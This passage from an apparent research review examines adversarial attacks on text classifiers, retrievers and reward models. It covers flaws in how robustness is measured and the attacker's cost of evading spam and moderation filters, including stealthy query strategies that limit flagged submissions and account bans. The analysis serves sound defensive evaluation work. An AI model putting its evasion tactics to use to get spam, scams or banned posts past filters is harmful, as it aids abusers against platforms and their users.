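| Classifier | TextFooler | TextFooler after recalibration | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug after recalibration |
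|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary training, confidence raised afterwards | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

Almost all of DDi-AT's apparent benefit disappears. Clean accuracy gives no warning, since it is between 87.9% and 89.0% in every row.

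Recalibration worked less well on a classifier with very low confidence, lowering its accuracy under DeepWordBug only from 32.2% to 31.5%. A slower method, which searches for the temperature that makes a trial attack most effective, lowered accuracy to 22.0%. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness test include at least recalibration.

Recalibration needs access to the logits. An attacker who sees only scores rounded to 100% can't recover the differences between them, so overconfidence may be a real obstacle to that attacker's score-based search. But label-only attacks don't need scores, and transfer attacks don't need any output from the defended classifier. When Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT on adversarial examples made for the ordinary classifier, its accuracy fell, though less than it did under attack after recalibration.

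Some gains remain after recalibration. Training with a temperature of 200 forces the classifier to push the logits further apart. This raised accuracy after recalibration from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while lowering clean accuracy by about one point. These gains are much smaller than those overconfidence appeared to give.

### Votes and random answers

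Voting can hide information from an attack in much the same way as overconfidence. Defences such as SAFER and RanMASK can combine the results for their random variants by averaging the logits or by counting votes, and the choice has a large effect on accuracy under TextFooler in Li and colleagues' AG News tests:

| Defence | Averaged logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
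| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Clean accuracy is the same with either method, but a vote share changes only when at least one variant's label changes. If all 100 variants agree, a swap that slightly lowers the confidence of each prediction leaves the vote at 100 to 0, so the score TextFooler uses to choose swaps doesn't change.

Voting also changes which version of RanMASK has the higher accuracy. Hiding 90% of the words works better with averaged logits, while hiding 5% works better with votes. But when 5% of the words are hidden, the simple proof above doesn't cover even one replaced word, because that word would appear in about 95% of the copies. The 68.6% is probably due much more to TextFooler's difficulties than to the classifier's resistance.

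Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the logits when testing a defence, and say that there were no effective attacks on voting defences in 2021. Label-only attacks have improved since then, as LBA's results against undefended BERT show. The voting version is also worth testing with a label-only attack, because a company may deploy that version.

Random variants create another difficulty if the classifier draws new ones for each query, because the same text can then receive different scores. Wang and colleagues used this as a defence by randomly replacing words, inserting adverbs or translating the text into another language and back before classifying it. Applying these changes once to finished adversarial examples made more than half of them harmless, and applying them during the attack also disrupted the search.

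The matching check is to submit each candidate several times and average the scores. Suppose the randomness makes a candidate's confidence vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the better of two candidates lowers the average confidence by 4 points more than the other. An attack that queries each candidate once picks the wrong one about 39% of the time, while an attack that averages 50 answers for each does so about 2% of the time. But a query cap can rule out this averaging, which is needed to test a random defence. The attack on the invented review would take 1,000 queries instead of 20, and Li and colleagues' cap would allow only 600 for a 12-word text.

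Averaging works well against random defences for images, but when Wang and colleagues adapted it to text, the attack success rate increased only slightly. They suggest this is partly because an image attack can follow an averaged gradient, while a text attack must choose between separate words. The small increase is some evidence that the randomness gives real protection, but it comes from a single adapted attack, so it provides only another upper bound on robustness.

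An adaptive attack takes account of how a defence works. Wang and colleagues also tested one against a program that detects altered texts. They made the attack reject every candidate that the detector flagged and continue searching, rather than running the attack first and then counting how many results the detector caught. Success rates fell sharply, which is more convincing evidence for the detector than a high detection rate on texts that were not selected to evade it.

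GenFighter, a defence by Islam and colleagues, generates random paraphrases of a suspicious text, keeps those that most resemble the training data and averages their predictions. It did better than the other defences in most of their tests, but those tests used standard attacks that don't average over the random paraphrases. An adaptive attack that does might narrow its lead.

### Old examples on a new classifier

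A researcher can save a lot of computing time by attacking the undefended classifier once and testing each defended one on the resulting texts. But those texts exploit the undefended classifier's mistakes, and a defended classifier may make different ones.

Islam and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three defended versions of RoBERTa, so their results measure the difference. They gave each version adversarial examples made for ordinary RoBERTa and also attacked it directly. The table compares the accuracies for BERT-Attack. RMLM, one of the defences, adds random noise to a text and then repairs it.

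| Classifier | AG News: old examples | AG News: new attack | SST-2: old examples | SST-2: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 58.3% | 58.3% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Flooding-X | 63.8% | 58.9% | 34.6% | 19.7% |
| RMLM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| GenFighter | 75.9% | 65.8% | 50.4% | 27.6% |

RMLM appears to add 12.4 points of accuracy on AG News when tested on old adversarial examples, but under a new attack, accuracy is 13.9 points lower than with no defence. Across all three attacks and both datasets, accuracy was higher on old examples than under new attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons.

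The old examples are a reasonable test of transfer, which is how Islam and colleagues present them. The results apply to an attacker who has a copy of the undefended classifier but can't query the defended one. Anyone who can query the defended classifier could repeat the new attack, so accuracy under attack for a defence should come from running the attack on that defence.

### Larger budgets

An attack can stop too soon even when it targets the right classifier. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) gives an example from outside text classification. It studies models that score texts, such as the retrievers that search engines use to find passages relevant to a query. The attack edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. The edits were crude, such as swapping characters or duplicating words, and the defended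 retriever had trained on edits of this kind.

| Attack budget | Ordinary retriever: success rate | Defended retriever: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 8 partial solutions with 8 variants each | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 16 partial solutions with 16 variants each | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training seems to prevent 87% of the successful attacks under the smaller budget, but it prevents only 22% under the larger one, which allows up to 16 times as many candidates. Tamber and colleagues conclude that the weaker attack gives a false sense of robustness.

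At the larger budget, the attack already succeeds on nearly every passage against the ordinary retriever, so raising the budget further can only narrow the gap. The gap at this budget therefore doesn't measure the true benefit of the training either. The training made the attack harder, raising the average number of steps from 63 to 263, with failures counted as 512. Both results are consistent with a defence that mostly delays the attack's success. Plotting success rate against budget for each model would show this much better than either row of the table.

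These attacks could also make hundreds of edits and leave the passage unreadable, which would be pointless for many attacks on a text classifier, so the exact percentages don't apply there. But the comparison is a good reason to increase the budget until the defended classifier's accuracy stops falling, instead of stopping when the undefended classifier's accuracy levels off.

### Several attacks on each text

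An attacker needs only one method that works. The stricter way to combine several attacks is to count a text as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly and every attack on it fails:

accuracy under all attacks = texts that survive every attack / all test texts

A classifier's average accuracy over several attacks does not show whether the attacks break the same texts. Suppose two attacks each leave 50 of 100 texts correctly labelled, so the average is 50%. Accuracy under all attacks is also 50% if the same 50 texts survive both, but it is 0% if each attack breaks the texts that the other missed.

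Li and colleagues' table doesn't show which texts survived each attack, but it does limit what accuracy under all three attacks could be. For FreeLB++ on AG News, that accuracy is at most 41.8%, the lowest of the three results. It could be as low as 0%, because the three attacks together had more than enough successes to cover every text. The upper limit is 38.6% for BERT trained on adversarial examples and 37.9% for RanMASK. FreeLB++ leads RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler, but by only 3.9 when each defence is measured under the attack that lowers its accuracy most. Results for each text could rank the defences differently.

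Adding attacks can only lower this figure and bring it closer to worst-case accuracy. It also gives the program more chances to count an altered text as a success when its meaning has changed, so readers need to check the successes from every attack. A text should count as broken only if at least one of its adversarial examples is valid.

The stricter count matters most for defences that train against a particular attack. Tamber and colleagues' retriever reduced the success rate of crude edits to 78.0%, but word changes chosen with gradients still succeeded in 100% of cases and words proposed by a language model in 99.7%. Combining several kinds of training helped more broadly when they tried it on a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers. Each attack edited a worse answer until it outscored a better one. Success rates fell from 93.3% to 62.7% for crude edits and from 95.3% to 64.7%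 for changes chosen with gradients. For words proposed by a language model, they fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, so the reward model could have withstood all three attacks in at most 3% of cases.

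## What the numbers say about the cost of real evasion

Someone who wants to get spam or a banned post past a filter has to decide whether the result is worth the cost. None of the four metrics measures that cost directly, although query count and modification rate are rough proxies for it. Researchers studying spam filters were already measuring it in 2005, long before the first attacks on BERT.

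### Counting words and queries in 2005

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, start from the message that the spammer would most like to send, the one with the best sales pitch. Every change makes it less effective, and some changes do more damage than others. They define the cost of an altered message x as

cost(x) = sum over all words i of aᵢ × |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if the altered message contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and x*ᵢ is the same for the ideal message. The cost of adding or removing word i is aᵢ. Removing the product's name, for example, would probably have a higher cost than removing most other words. If every aᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of words the spammer adds or removes.

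Lowd and Meek study how close a spammer can get, with a reasonable number of queries, to changing the ideal spam as little as possible while still getting it past the filter. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate email and brings it closer to the ideal spam by undoing one difference at a time, or replacing two differences with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. For filters that add up a weight for each word, and when every change counts equally, they prove that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal spam. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words the filter uses.

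*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends this kind of result to the wider class of filters for which either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex region. Neural networks such as BERT generally don't have boundaries this simple, so the guarantees don't apply to them.

Lowd and Meek tested their algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. They measured each attack by the number of words it changed.

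| Words the spammer could use | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the messages had an evasion cost within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. Limiting the spammer to common words cut the queries roughly tenfold but required more changes, so neither the query count nor the number of changes alone shows which attack a spammer would prefer.

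These medians exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attack failed at its first step. In that step, the attack could change only the body of the email, and other features sometimes determined the label too strongly for those edits to change it. Lowd and Meek expect that a spammer could usually get around this by editing the subject line or starting from different messages.

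Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also tested a simpler attack that only adds words typical of legitimate email to the spam. To find such words, the attacker constructs two messages that differ by a single word, one barely blocked and the other barely accepted. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked message, and any word that gets it through is a good one. A more thorough version also adds words typical of spam and checks which good words outweigh them.

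The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares ordinary English with public spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Takes the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Looks for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

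Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes without an attack, but it was much easier to evade once the spammer could query it.

### The price of a valid success

Estimating the cost of a more recent attack requires two further figures: the price of a query and the penalty for submitting a text that the filter blocks. For an attacker with many interchangeable texts,

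cost per valid success = (queries × price + blocked submissions × penalty) / (success rate × share valid)

Queries and blocked submissions are averages per attacked text, and the share valid is the share of successes that human readers accept. Take an invented attack that uses 300 queries per text at $0.001 each and succeeds on 80% of texts, with 60% of the successes valid. If there is no penalty, a valid success costs

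0.30 / (0.80 × 0.60) ≈ $0.63

Now suppose the filter blocks 250 of the 300 submissions and each block costs the attacker $0.05:

(0.30 + 12.50) / (0.80 × 0.60) ≈ $26.67

Queries now account for only about 2% of the total cost. An attack that used twice as many queries but had half as many blocked would cost $14.27 per valid success, although it would rank as less efficient by query count.

The averages have to include failed attempts, which papers often leave out. If successful attacks average 300 queries and failed ones 1,000, the overall average is 440, and the cost without penalties rises from $0.63 to $0.92. An attacker who wants only valid texts must also check which ones are valid. Paying someone 10 cents to read each successful text would add about 17 cents to the cost of each valid one.

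*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (Li and Yang, 2022) estimates that generating one adversarial example against a cloud service costs $0.50 to $1. The estimate uses Google's price at the time and assumes 1,000 queries of 500 characters each, or $0.0005 to $0.001 per query. The invented price above is at the top of that range.

The estimate counts two 500-character texts as one billing unit. If the service charged at least one unit for every text, the cost would double. The estimate also leaves out invalid successes and penalties. Without penalties, the cost is proportional to the service's price.

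An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by learning from earlier attacks. Li and Yang train a simple model on all previous queries, including the unsuccessful ones, to predict which words are worth replacing. Within a single text, they also record the direction in which the most effective replacement so far, the one that lowered the classifier's confidence the most, moved the word's vector. For the next word, they try only synonyms that move its vector in a similar direction.

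Against BERT on IMDB, this reduced TextFooler's average number of queries from 1,134 to 404. At the prices above, the cost per text falls from about $0.57–$1.13 to $0.20–$0.40, although IMDB reviews are longer than 500 characters and would probably cost more. Li and Yang describe the overall reduction as 3 to 30 times, but for TextFooler's greedy search it was only 1.8 to 2.8 times. The large reductions were for a genetic search that originally needed thousands of queries.

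A cost of about a dollar is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious commercial motive. The number of queries may still be a problem for the attacker. Li and Yang point out that a filter's operator would find so many submissions suspicious.

### When a blocked query costs more

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that attack research should stop treating all queries as equally expensive. A user can upload many harmless photos to a social network without attracting attention, but a few prohibited ones may get the account suspended. They call a query "flagged" if the classifier gives it a label that the attacker wants to avoid, and define the cost of an attack as

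cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × flag cost

This is the top half of the formula for cost per valid success, with a flagged query as a blocked submission.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules that Facebook and X published in 2023 to estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an unflagged one. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which the researchers guess means five to ten. They conclude that a flagged query is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times worse.

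The invented penalty of $0.05 per block is only 50 times the price of a query. It would be about right if a replacement account cost $0.35 and lasted for seven blocked posts. With a penalty 1,000 times the price of a query, or $1 per block, the same attack would cost about $521 per valid success. The result depends so heavily on the penalty that it makes little sense to quote a cost for "evading BERT" without saying where the classifier is running.

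Debenedetti and colleagues ran their experiments on images. At least half of the queries were flagged in the existing label-only attacks they tested. Many of these attacks repeatedly search for the point between two images where the label changes. Binary search finds it quickly by testing the midpoint and halving the interval, but about half of its queries are flagged. Moving in small steps from the unflagged image towards the flagged one gets only the last query flagged, but it takes many more queries.

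In a test on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures, the usual attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The stealthier attack needed more queries, 311, but only 79 were flagged. If each account were banned after seven violations, the usual attack would require 25 accounts and the stealthier one 12. These account figures are hypothetical, because the tested service sells image classification and doesn't penalise customers for flagged images.

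*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) objects that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. One of the stealthy attacks makes about a million of them for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flagged posts use up ten accounts. A million unflagged posts use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account after reaching the daily limit of 2,400 posts. An attacker with one account could wait until the next day instead, but would need more than a year to make a million posts.

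Their framework works for any ratio between the two costs. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the interval. This is binary search when c = 1 and becomes a series of small steps when c is very large. They found that at a ratio of 1,000, ordinary binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

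The method of counting costs applies unchanged to text, but the search methods are harder to transfer. They can move one image towards another by tiny amounts, whereas a text changes by at least a character or a word. Salmani and colleagues mention this as a difficulty in adapting their framework to language models.

A label-only text attack could still use the same idea when it restores original words after a random start. Suppose the random start changed 32 words, and the attack restores them in a fixed order to find the last point where the filter still accepts the text. If every stopping point is equally likely, binary search takes five queries, of which the filter blocks 2.5 on average. Restoring one word at a time takes 16.5 queries on average, but the filter blocks at most one. At $0.001 per query and $0.05 per blocked query, binary search costs about 13 cents and restoring one word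 at a time costs about 6.5 cents. This assumes that restoring more words never makes a blocked text acceptable again, which may not hold for a neural network.

Score-based text attacks have a bigger problem. They start from the original text and stop soon after they evade the classifier, so most of their queries still get the label the attacker wants to avoid. Suppose that label is "positive" in the invented film review. The classifier returned it for 18 of TextFooler's 20 queries. Against BERT on MR, TextFooler averaged 166 queries per review. If nearly all of these were blocked, with a limit of seven violations per account, one review would take more than 20 accounts.

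Debenedetti and colleagues make a similar point about score-based attacks on images, and doubt that security systems would reveal confidence scores. They recommend that papers report flagged and total queries separately so readers can decide how much weight to give each. An attack program already receives the label for every query, so it could easily count the flagged ones. They also suggest a new measure for defences, the number of flagged queries an attack needs before it succeeds.

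### What a changed word costs

Modification rate could represent damage to the message, suspicion among readers or the work of editing, which are quite different burdens for an evader. Each edit adds work for someone who rewrites posts by hand, but almost none if a program makes the changes.

The damage to the message depends on which words change. Adding 29 good words to a 100-word advert gives a modification rate of 29% but leaves the sales pitch intact. Replacing only the product's name gives a rate of 1%, but the advert may sell nothing. The modification rate can't reflect this difference, which Lowd and Meek's weights aᵢ can represent.

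Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether an attack looks suspicious. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice an attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that invalid words and bad grammar make an attack unlikely to work on a real system, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot them. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) argues instead that real attackers have no reason to obey limits designed to keep changes imperceptible.

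Spam supports the second view. Lowd and Meek describe spammers writing "vi@gra" to get past filters. Any reader would notice the misspelling but still understand the offer, so it may make the spam only slightly less effective. The same is probably true of an insult with a few letters swapped to get past a toxicity detector, because its target will still understand it.

But a fake product review and a phishing email that claims to be from a bank both depend on the reader's trust. If only half of the valid successes in the invented example also raised no suspicion, the cost of a usable text would double from $26.67 to $53.33.

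An attacker can sometimes easily hide changes that would otherwise make readers suspicious. A list of good words at the end of an email looks odd, but Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer could search the internet for paragraphs that contain many of those words. They also suggest using a language model to turn the list into sentences, which has become far easier since 2005.

### Reusing a success

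The cost formula counts each success as one text getting past the filter once, but a spammer may send the same text thousands of times. If an attacker spends $26.67 to produce a successful text and 10,000 copies get through, each delivered copy costs about a quarter of a cent.

Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for building a word list that gets 10 million emails past a filter. But if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 queries might be too many. The first case is one query per 100 delivered emails, and the second is ten queries per account.

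Their naive Bayes results show when it is worth looking for better words. Suppose a query costs $0.001 and each added word costs the spammer $0.0001 per message in lost responses. Using the first good words instead of the words chosen without queries costs $3.08 and saves 53 words per message, so it pays for itself after about 580 messages. Searching for the best words costs another $58.90 and saves 30 more words per message, which takes about 19,600 messages to recover. A small spammer might reasonably use the words chosen without queries, even though that attack looks worst in the table.

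Transfer attacks save even more when blocked submissions are expensive. Suppose a transfer attack succeeds half the time, roughly as Yu and colleagues' did on MR, and 60% of its successes are valid. It submits each text only once, so the filter blocks half a submission per text on average:

(0.001 + 0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.60) ≈ $0.09

This is about 300 times cheaper than the $26.67 attack, although its success rate is 30 points lower. Even if only 10% of the successes were valid, the cost would be $0.52. The calculation leaves out preparation costs, which the attacker can spread over every later text. It also applies only to an attacker with many interchangeable texts.

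Retraining a filter limits how long an attack keeps working. Lowd and Meek added good words to the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, gave those messages extra weight, and retrained the filters on them along with the original 500,000. They then tested the filters on another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, the attacks had reduced the amount of blocked spam by 63% to nearly 100%. After retraining, the filters blocked at least 99.8% as much attacked spam as they had blocked before the attack, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary spam.

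The test apparently used the same word lists as the retraining, so it doesn't show how the filters would handle new lists. Lowd and Meek say the benefit depends on whether the filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, and they "assume (and hope!)" that it can. If retraining stops the $26.67 text after 1,000 deliveries instead of 10,000, the cost per delivered copy rises from about 0.27 cents to 2.7 cents, though an attack success rate measured just after each round of retraining might not change.

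### The rest of the system

Published success rates usually describe attacks on a classifier alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* points out that companies use models inside larger systems, and an attacker has to get past the whole system. Suppose human moderators or sender checks catch 40% of the valid texts that fool the classifier. The cost of getting one through then rises from $26.67 to $44.44, even though the classifier is no more robust.

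Rate limits add delays as well as costs. An attacker who can submit only 50 texts a day needs six days for a 300-query attack, and the filter may change in that time. Yu and colleagues note that an operator who detects too many queries in a short time can deny access. Some systems also give the sender no sign of whether a message got through, which rules out attacks that depend on the classifier's output unless the attacker has another way to check. Lowd and Meek's spammer checks with a test account protected by the same filter.

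The success rate also has to be measured on the label change the attacker needs. If the 80% in the invented example is the average of 95% for legitimate emails and 65% for spam, a spammer's cost rises from $26.67 to $32.82, all else being equal.

Tests on deployed services usually leave out most of these obstacles. Yu and colleagues attacked Amazon's sentiment classifier, which is meant for customers who want to classify text, not for stopping people who break Amazon's rules. The commercial image detector that Debenedetti and colleagues tested is similar, so neither test measures how hard it is to evade a moderation team.

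*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a related objection to many supposedly real-world attacks, drawing mainly on case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. In some cases, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a production system without malicious intent, so it was unclear who would want to do the same or how much risk the attack posed. The Amazon test fits this description, since few people have a motive to fool a sentiment classifier they are paying to use.

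There is also little sign that real attackers use the more technical methods. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote a paper on the gap between research and practice whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has evaded intrusion detection this way, and for the view that simple changes are more practical because they need no queries and no knowledge of the model.

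Both later papers are about computer networks, and successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods, so the lack of evidence isn't conclusive. It also counts little against TextFooler or PWWS, which don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients might try random changes and keep the best ones. In the paper's own gradient-based attack, testing more candidates at each step helped only up to a point.

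If attackers prefer simple methods, the most realistic attack in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments may be the one that used no queries. It required adding more words than the other attacks, but the spammer needed only public text and some old spam to choose them.
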